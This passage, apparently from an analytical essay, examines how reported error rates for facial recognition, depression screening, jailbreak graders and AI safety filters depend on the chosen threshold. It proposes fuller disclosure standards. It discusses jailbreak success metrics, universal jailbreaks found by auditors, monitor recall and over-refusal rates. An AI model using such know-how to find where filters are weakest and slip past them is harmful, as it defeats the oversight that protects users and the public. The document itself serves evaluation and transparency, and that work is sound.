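Philp stated the threshold, so anyone could check the claim against the laboratory's results. In a later exchange recorded in the House of Lords' *Police*, a government speaker said that the laboratory had found no statistically significant difference by gender or race in the algorithm South Wales Police used, but the passage gives no threshold. A police force that heard only this version would not know that lowering the threshold by 0.02 could bring the imbalance back. The finding at 0.6 is also weaker than it sounds, because a threshold that produces few false positives leaves little data for detecting a difference between groups.

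The laboratory evaluated a newer system at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, on a scale where higher again means more alike. Its summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, which implies that at least one was significant at 50. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) lists 55, 60 and 65 as thresholds at which the laboratory found no significant bias. If both documents describe the same test, the list omits the only threshold with an unfavourable result. A force that runs the system at 60 has an innocent reason to omit it, since results at 50 do not show how the system performs at 60. The omission would matter if the force later lowered its threshold.

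### Amazon Rekognition in 2018

Both sides of a dispute can pick a threshold that suits them. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the service wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%, at Amazon's default threshold of 80%.

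People of colour made up 20% of Congress but accounted for 11 of the 28 false matches, or nearly 40%. An even spread would give five or six. If false matches fell on members at random, 11 or more would be of people of colour about 1.5% of the time. The disparity is therefore probably real at the default threshold, but 28 matches are too few to measure its size well.

Amazon replied that the threshold was wrong for the purpose. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* describes a post by Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division. Wood wrote that Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police work, and that it had run a similar test at that threshold, with more than 30 times as many faces, without misidentifying any members of Congress.

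The ACLU answered by citing Amazon's earlier advice to police. In June 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions that set the threshold at 85% for finding people in arrest photographs with Rekognition. The timeline in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* also shows that Amazon's advice became stricter. On the day the ACLU published its test, Amazon said that it guided police to use 95%, and the next day it said 99%.

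The 2017 instructions are good evidence that Amazon had not always advised police to use 99%. The change from 95% to 99% within a day is weaker evidence, because the two statements are consistent if Amazon meant 95% as a minimum. Neither shows how many of the 28 false matches would have remained at 85%, the setting in the police instructions.

Amazon's own test did not report how often Rekognition found the right person at a 99% threshold. Without that figure, even a result with no false matches can't show that 99% was a workable setting, because a high enough threshold eliminates false matches by matching nobody. Amazon could have measured both false and correct matches by testing the ACLU's photographs, along with second photographs of people in the database, at 80%, 85%, 95% and 99%.

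### Published cutoffs compared with full patient data

Medical researchers have measured how much selective reporting distorts published results. The PHQ-9 questionnaire asks nine questions about symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Doctors usually treat a score of 10 or more as a sign of possible depression, but studies of the questionnaire's accuracy often report other cutoffs too, especially the ones that worked best in their own data.

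Levis and colleagues (2017), in *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, obtained the original patient data for 13 of the 16 studies in an earlier review. With these data, they could calculate accuracy at every cutoff in every study and compare it with an average of the published figures alone. Eleven of the 13 studies had published results for the standard cutoff of 10, but only three to six had published results for any other cutoff.

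At the standard cutoff, the published and complete results were similar. At other cutoffs, published recall (which doctors call sensitivity) differed from the complete figure by 5 to 15 percentage points. The published and complete results differed by no more than one percentage point at any cutoff in the share of people without depression whom the questionnaire correctly cleared.

Across part of the range, published recall rose as the cutoff rose. This could not happen with complete data, because raising the cutoff cannot catch more patients. It happened because the figures for different cutoffs came from different studies. Researchers tended to report results for lower cutoffs when the questionnaire missed many patients at a cutoff of 10, and for higher cutoffs when it caught nearly all of them.

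| Cutoff | Recall, first study | Recall, second study | Average of all results | Average of published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 98%, unpublished | 89% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 92% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 12 | 50%, unpublished | 85% | 67.5% | 85% |

The published average is too low at a cutoff of 8 and too high at 12, although every published number is correct. Neupane, Levis and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a larger comparison, using data from 30 PHQ-9 studies with 11,773 participants. Published results typically understated recall by 6 points at cutoffs below the standard one and overstated it by 7 points at cutoffs above it.

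This is the strongest kind of evidence because it compares the results researchers published with all the results they could have published. It doesn't show their motives, since reporting the best cutoff was common practice and a researcher who followed it in good faith would still have contributed to the bias. The results at 10 also suggest that a field can limit this bias by agreeing on a cutoff in advance, provided nearly everyone reports it.

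### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

A scoring rule can also contain a cutoff. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, often with a sharp jump in performance between them. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability that appears without warning is hard to prepare for.

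*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how their answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% would score zero about nine times in ten.

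"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers score the answers. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers, or tested them on more questions, most of the apparent jump disappeared. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced a sudden "ability" on purpose in small image models by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error was below a fixed cutoff.

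One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. A multiplication with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that almost runs is of little use. A sudden rise in usable answers can be real even when token accuracy rises steadily. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a second objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that measure passed a certain level and then improved, even when the scoring was continuous.

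The argument therefore shows that scoring can create or exaggerate a jump, but not that it created all of them. It also isn't evidence that anyone picked a scoring rule to make a jump look sharp, since exact-match scoring was already standard for many of the tasks. Recording partial progress as well helps when watching for a dangerous ability, because an all-or-nothing rule gives the same zero to a model that completes eight of ten steps of an attack and a model that completes none.

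### Attack success rates and the grader's cutoff

Tests of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. A grader, often another language model, scores each answer, and answers that reach a cutoff count as successes. Papers use different scales and cutoffs. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) counted only answers that scored 10 out of 10. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who studied how fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, counted only answers that scored 5 out of 5, but also reported the average score.

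The choice of cutoff can determine which of two attacks looks worse. Suppose a grader scores answers from 1 to 5 for two attacks, each tried on 100 requests. The first attack gets mostly vague answers, with 5 answers scoring 5, 55 scoring 3 and 40 scoring 1. The second gets 25 answers that score 5 and 75 refusals that score 1. With a cutoff of 5, the success rates are 5% and 25%, so the second attack looks more dangerous. With a cutoff of 3, they are 60% and 25%, so the first looks more dangerous. The first also looks more dangerous by average score, 2.3 against 2.0, even though it produced a fifth as many fully harmful answers.

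Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the choice of threshold affects real test results. Many earlier graders counted any answer that was not a refusal as at least a partial success, so they overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgments. The paper's own grader gives refusals zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. It showed that several well-known attacks produced mostly useless answers, partly because the tricks that stopped a model from refusing also made its answers worse.

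Anthropic's 2026 tests of its weapons classifiers used a second kind of cutoff, the number of questions an attack has to work on. The final system did better than the rebuilt original whether an attack had to work on more than five of the eight questions or all eight, so the comparison does not depend on which of these cutoffs is used. But "no universal jailbreak" and "one high-risk attack" describe the same test of the final system, and reporting only the first makes the system look better.

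### Opportunity and proof at AI companies

AI companies can report selectively, just as the researchers who studied the PHQ-9 could. AWS advertises that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content without naming the setting, and Anthropic announced an 85% drop in biology fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 without giving a miss rate. These omissions are the weakest kind of evidence in the table at the start of this section. A company may withhold a threshold because it fears helping attackers, although the threshold is of little use to someone who cannot see the scores. It may also omit a rate because it never measured it.

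Proving selective reporting would require the company's full results: the score of every test request, every threshold it tried, the dates, and the figures it chose to publish. An outsider can sometimes reconstruct part of this. AWS's customers can choose among three filter settings, so a tester could run the same requests at each and see how much the results vary. If a company hides both the scores and the threshold, the evidence has to come from an auditor with access or from internal documents like those of the police chiefs.

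## Reporting a safety result that holds at one threshold

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Recent cards often give the share of harmful requests that a filter catches but not the share of harmless ones that it flags. A reader needs both to place the filter on its ROC curve.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the biology filter for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether that content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. On a sample meant to represent real traffic, the classifier caught 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%.

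The card gives no false positive rate for this classifier, and a reader can't calculate one without the base rate. With recall R, precision P and base rate b, the false positive rate is

F = R × (1 − P)/P × b/(1 − b).

Here the false positive rate is 0.343 × b/(1 − b), where b is the share of the sample that was about biology. If a tenth of the sample was about biology, the classifier flagged 3.8% of everything else, and if half was, it flagged 34%. A false positive at this stage does little harm, because it only sends the content to the second stage. The card's description suggests that OpenAI chose the threshold on the same sample it reported results for. If so, a recall of at least 95% was certain in advance.

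Later cards vary in what they report about filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor but doesn't give its error rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives recall for the biology and cybersecurity monitors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both rates from SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model with its biology safeguards on. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports both rates for the model without its filters. In the table, the target content is biology for the topic classifier and harmful content for the rest.

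| Test | Threshold | Target content caught | Other content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Set for at least 95% recall | 96.0% | Precision only, 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | Not given | 83.8% | Precision only, 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, cyber monitor | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6, biology monitor | Not given | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6, cyber monitor | Not given | 80.6% | Not given |
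| GPT-6 Astra with biology safeguards | Not given | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 without filters | No visible score | 94.67% | 0% |

The monitor results for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 cover particular harms, but OpenAI does not break them down by language or user group.

Some cards describe a threshold in words, which can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes the thresholds of Astra's monitor for actions the user did not authorise as "conservative". This presumably means that they are low and flag a lot, because OpenAI adds that the monitor may still miss some misbehaviour. But an engineer worried about interrupting users would call a high threshold conservative. Anthropic's "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 at least has a clear direction.

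The way a developer collects test requests can also make a result look better than it is. To test how Fable 5.1's filters handle searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes. If the sample contained only traffic that the probes had flagged, it left out any harmful requests the probes had missed, and the measured recall was probably too high.

### What the second error rate reveals

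SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. By the signal detection formulas, d′ fell from 2.74 for Sol to 2.62 for Astra, and c fell from 0.95 to 0.36.

Astra with its safeguards was therefore about as good as Sol at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it refused more of both. A reader who saw only the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% might attribute it to better safeguards, though a lower threshold could have produced the same rise. The calculation assumes normal curves of equal width and is sensitive to rounding. If the 1% is a rounded figure, Sol's d′ could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.0.

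OpenAI's own biology test of both models without their filters gives a more favourable result. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, and wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. If we count every safe response as a refusal, d′ rises from 3.9 to 4.9, so on these requests Astra was both more cautious than Sol and better at distinguishing severe requests from harmless ones.

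### The tested setting and the deployed one

The choice of test prompts can greatly change a model's failure rate. On difficult prompts involving hate or harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unacceptable answer 1.8% of the time. OpenAI also had Sol answer a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that 0.0086% of answers would break its harassment policy, about 1/200 of the first rate. Both rates can be right, because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly, while few ordinary conversations involve harassment.

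OpenAI and Anthropic usually test refusals without the filters used when a model is deployed. This is a good way to check the model itself, but it doesn't measure what users experience. Anthropic ran its tests both on the API (the interface for developers) with no system prompt and on its claude.ai website with a nearly final system prompt. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely and the share of harmless ones that it refused.

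| Model | Handled safely, API | Handled safely, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests worst of the four models on the API, but practically tied for best on claude.ai. The website's system prompt made every model safer on harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones, as a lower threshold for refusal would. A company that builds on the API with its own system prompt can't assume that either set of figures applies to its product.

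Anthropic gives margins of error for all of these rates except the 0%. Each figure in the table is an average over all 16 policy areas and seven languages tested. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse these requests but then give related practical details, and Anthropic, which graded strictly on purpose, often counted these responses as failures.

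One model can also run at several operating points at once. OpenAI sets stricter limits on Astra for users it believes are under 18 and accounts it considers high-risk, and looser limits for vetted security professionals, through access called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write exploits that prove a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. A refusal rate for Astra therefore means little unless the report names the type of access.

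Reasoning effort is another setting that a report should name. For the August release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most use happens there. The results may not hold at higher settings.

A report should also describe how the parts of a system work together, as Google's filters for Gemini show. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has deployed activation probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and that pairing probes with prompted classifiers (language models instructed to judge requests) gave the best accuracy while using little compute. The operating point of a two-stage filter depends on both stages. If the first stage passes 96% of harmful requests to the second, and the second flags 84% of those, the whole filter catches 81%.

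Developers also describe the effect of safeguards as a level of remaining risk. Meta (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its model Muse Spark 1.1 reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Muse Spark Contemplating reasons for longer, and Meta reached the same conclusion about its chemical and biological risks after checking that safeguards built for the original Muse Spark still worked. A risk level combines error rates with judgments about what the model can do and who might misuse it, so two filters with quite different error rates could lead to the same level.

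### What a full report contains

Someone who publishes an error rate for a filter should state the following:

1. The version of the classifier, the threshold, any other stages or system prompt, and what happens to a flagged request.
2. Who chose the threshold, when, by what rule and on which data. If that person had already seen test results, the report should say so and list the other thresholds tried.
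3. Both error rates, with the number of requests behind each, a 95% interval, and an account of where the harmless and harmful requests came from and who labelled them.
4. Both error rates at a threshold on either side of the one in use.
5. Both error rates for each group of users and each kind of harm, including harmless requests on the same subject as the harm.
6. The range of thresholds and the kinds of traffic for which the claim holds.
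7. The changes that would void the claim, and the date of the next test.

In a refusal test, the model shows no score, so the report gives the exact model, system prompt and reasoning setting in place of a threshold. Results from a more cautious and a less cautious system prompt can replace the results at nearby thresholds.

Results at neighbouring thresholds matter because a small change in the threshold can reverse a conclusion, as it did for the police algorithm tested at 0.6. The tester should choose these thresholds before the test, because choosing them afterwards is another way to select a good result.

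A tester can make a claim about a whole range of thresholds with little extra work by measuring both ends. Recall is lowest at the top of the range and the false positive rate is highest at the bottom, so these two measurements give the worst value of each for any threshold in the range, as long as nothing else changes.

### A bare claim rewritten

"Our filter blocks 84% of harmful requests" is true of the invented classifier at threshold 2. Suppose its owner tests it on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, with separate samples for the second group of users and for chemistry. The company could then write:

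> Version 4 of our filter, with its threshold at 2, blocks 84% of harmful requests (95% interval 82% to 86%) and 2.3% of harmless ones (2.0% to 2.6%). These rates are for English requests from our main group of users, on subjects other than chemistry. The harmless requests come from our traffic in March 2026, and our red team wrote the harmful ones that month. Our safety team set the threshold in February, using 5,000 other harmless requests and a false positive limit of 2.5%, and did not change it after the test. The filter blocks 6.7% of harmless requests from our second group of users. It blocks only 31% of harmful chemistry requests, so we do not claim that it prevents misuse of chemistry. At any threshold from 1.75 to 2.25, the filter blocks at least 74% of harmful requests and at most 4.5% of harmless ones. The claim no longer holds if we replace the classifier, move the threshold outside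 this range, or find that the filter blocks more than 3% of all requests in any week. It expires on September 30 unless we repeat the test with new harmful requests.

The company would publish the detailed results in a table, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first three rows use the main sample.

| Requests | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 1.75 | 401 of 10,000 (3.6–4.4%) | 894 of 1,000 (87–91%) |
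| Main sample | 2 | 228 of 10,000 (2.0–2.6%) | 841 of 1,000 (82–86%) |
| Main sample | 2.25 | 122 of 10,000 (1.0–1.5%) | 773 of 1,000 (75–80%) |
| Second group | 2 | 67 of 1,000 (5.3–8.4%) | 168 of 200 (78–88%) |
| Chemistry | 2 | 80 of 500 (13–20%) | 62 of 200 (25–38%) |

The limits of 74% and 4.5% allow for sampling error at the two ends of the range. The weekly check leaves some margin, because the filter should block about 2.4% of all requests if one in a thousand is harmful. That check would not reveal a rise in harmful requests that the filter misses, so the claim also has an expiry date.

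The full report could change a customer's decision. A chemistry tutoring company that read only the bare claim would learn that the filter stops most harmful requests, but not that it misses about two-thirds of harmful chemistry requests and blocks about one in six harmless ones.

### Existing reporting rules

Medical researchers already have a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, STARD 2015. Under it, they should define each cutoff, explain why they used it, and say whether they chose it in advance or explored it afterwards. They should also report the counts behind their results and confidence intervals for estimates of accuracy. They can still report the cutoff that worked best in their own data, but readers then know to expect worse results in new patients.

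The threshold for ChatGPT agent shows that this distinction isn't always clear. A developer can set a minimum recall in advance and still take the threshold itself from the test data, so a report should explain how each was chosen. The rule also doesn't require authors to publish results at every cutoff they tried. Publishing them all would have prevented the distortion in published results for the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

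In biometrics, testers usually report false matches and missed matches together, often as a curve over many thresholds. ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard for testing biometric systems, covers how to measure and report both. Testers also use the "rule of 30", under which a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. By this rule, measuring a false positive rate of 1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests, and a rate of 0.05% takes about 60,000. The rule assumes the errors are independent.

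The Home Office lists the threshold for each use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* covers 18 deployments at the Welsh port of Holyhead, ten of them from February 2026. All used a threshold of 0.64, with watchlists of 1,942 to 6,535 people. Its table also gives the number of faces scanned, correct and incorrect alerts, and outcomes such as arrests. In total, the cameras scanned 10,264 faces and produced no incorrect alerts, so the upper bound on the rate of incorrect alerts is about 0.03% if each face counts as an independent observation.

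This is more than most system cards give, but the table doesn't name the algorithm, and 0.64 can mean different things on different systems. It also doesn't break the results down by ethnicity, sex or age, or show how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras without an alert. Police could find that out only by sending volunteers past the cameras. Two deployments list an intervention and an arrest or other outcome but no alerts, so the table may also contain recording errors.

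The rules for AI are less specific about error rates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to report the risks and safeguards of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary of the report, without details that would weaken the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance on safeguards against misuse asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan further tests after release. A developer could probably follow both without publishing a false positive rate.

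Together, these rules would cover most of what AI reports need. A report would describe how the cutoff was chosen (from medicine), give both error rates over a range of thresholds (from biometrics), and record the setting in each deployment (from the Home Office). The rules would not settle which harms and groups to test separately, which for AI filters depends on what the model can do and who uses it.

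### Security and disclosure

Some developers withhold details of their safeguards for security reasons. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal safeguards report and leaves out information that could be useful to attackers. For example, if a company publishes recall for each kind of harm, attackers learn where its filter is weakest. Someone who has a copy of the classifier could also use the exact threshold to check which wordings get through.

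An attacker learns little about how to get a harmful request past a filter from its false positive rate, so security is a poor reason to withhold that rate. For GPT-5.6's cyber monitor, OpenAI left out the false positive rate but published the recall, which is more sensitive. The recall was 80.6%, so attackers know that the monitor missed about one in five of the difficult cases in its test.

Companies already publish details that seem more useful to an attacker than a threshold on a hidden score. Anthropic lists dozens of cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block or allow. The list also helps legitimate users, which is a good reason to publish it, but false positive rates would help them too. The British government's position on face matching is also hard to defend on security grounds, because the Home Office publishes the threshold for cameras at Holyhead but would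 not disclose the one for searches of custody photographs.

Developers can give the most sensitive details to auditors and publish what the auditors find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the exact wording of its policy, the monitor's written reasoning and the classifiers' labels during testing. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round up to the model's release, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

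Real attackers wouldn't have had this information, so the institute's success overstates how easily they would get past the monitor. The published result still gives readers a much better idea of the monitor's limits than its recall does, without revealing the attacks. An overall verdict, like the one Anthropic reported from US government testers of Fable 5, is less useful because readers can't compare it with the results for another filter.

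For harms where even recall is sensitive, a company could publish a minimum recall, such as "at least 75% for every kind of harm", and have an auditor confirm it. This hides which kind of harm has the lowest recall but still gives customers a figure to rely on. The company would have to update the minimum if recall for any kind of harm fell below it.

### Practical objections

Thresholds and models can change faster than companies write reports. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. A claim about a range of thresholds still holds after small adjustments, and after a larger one the company can recount its saved test scores at the new threshold.

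A new classifier takes more work, but the company can immediately mark the old result as out of date and publish the new result when it is ready. OpenAI keeps a dated change log for the Astra system card. On September 22, it used the log to announce corrected results for a health test run with the wrong configuration. A similar log of threshold changes would let customers see whether a published error rate still applies to the filter they are using.

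Rates for small groups are harder to report. If a filter flags two of 60 harmless requests from one group, the measured rate is 3.3%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 11.4%. Journalists may report the 3.3% as if it were exact, or a competitor may present chance variation as discrimination. But if the company leaves the group out, readers may assume that it checked and found no problem.

The company can publish the counts and the interval, and state that the test was too small to support a conclusion about the group. It can also combine tests as long as the classifier and threshold stay the same. Ten tests with the same result would give 20 flags in 600 requests and an interval of 2.2% to 5.1%, provided the requests are independent. For very small groups, even the counts could reveal something about individuals. The company may then have to merge groups, which can hide the difference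 it was looking for.

So many numbers could also confuse readers. Most people who see a safety claim will never read a table with intervals at three thresholds, and a company could use a long report to bury a bad result. The report's first sentence should therefore give both rates without statistical terms: "At its current setting, the filter stops about 84 of every 100 harmful requests and wrongly stops about 2 of every 100 harmless ones."

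If the filter performs badly for a particular group or harm, a company should say so in the next sentence. The most important limits need to be in the claim itself, because people who repeat it will leave out the footnotes. Officials did much the same with the claim about the Home Office's new face-matching algorithm. If the company has room for only two numbers, it should give the two error rates at the threshold in use.
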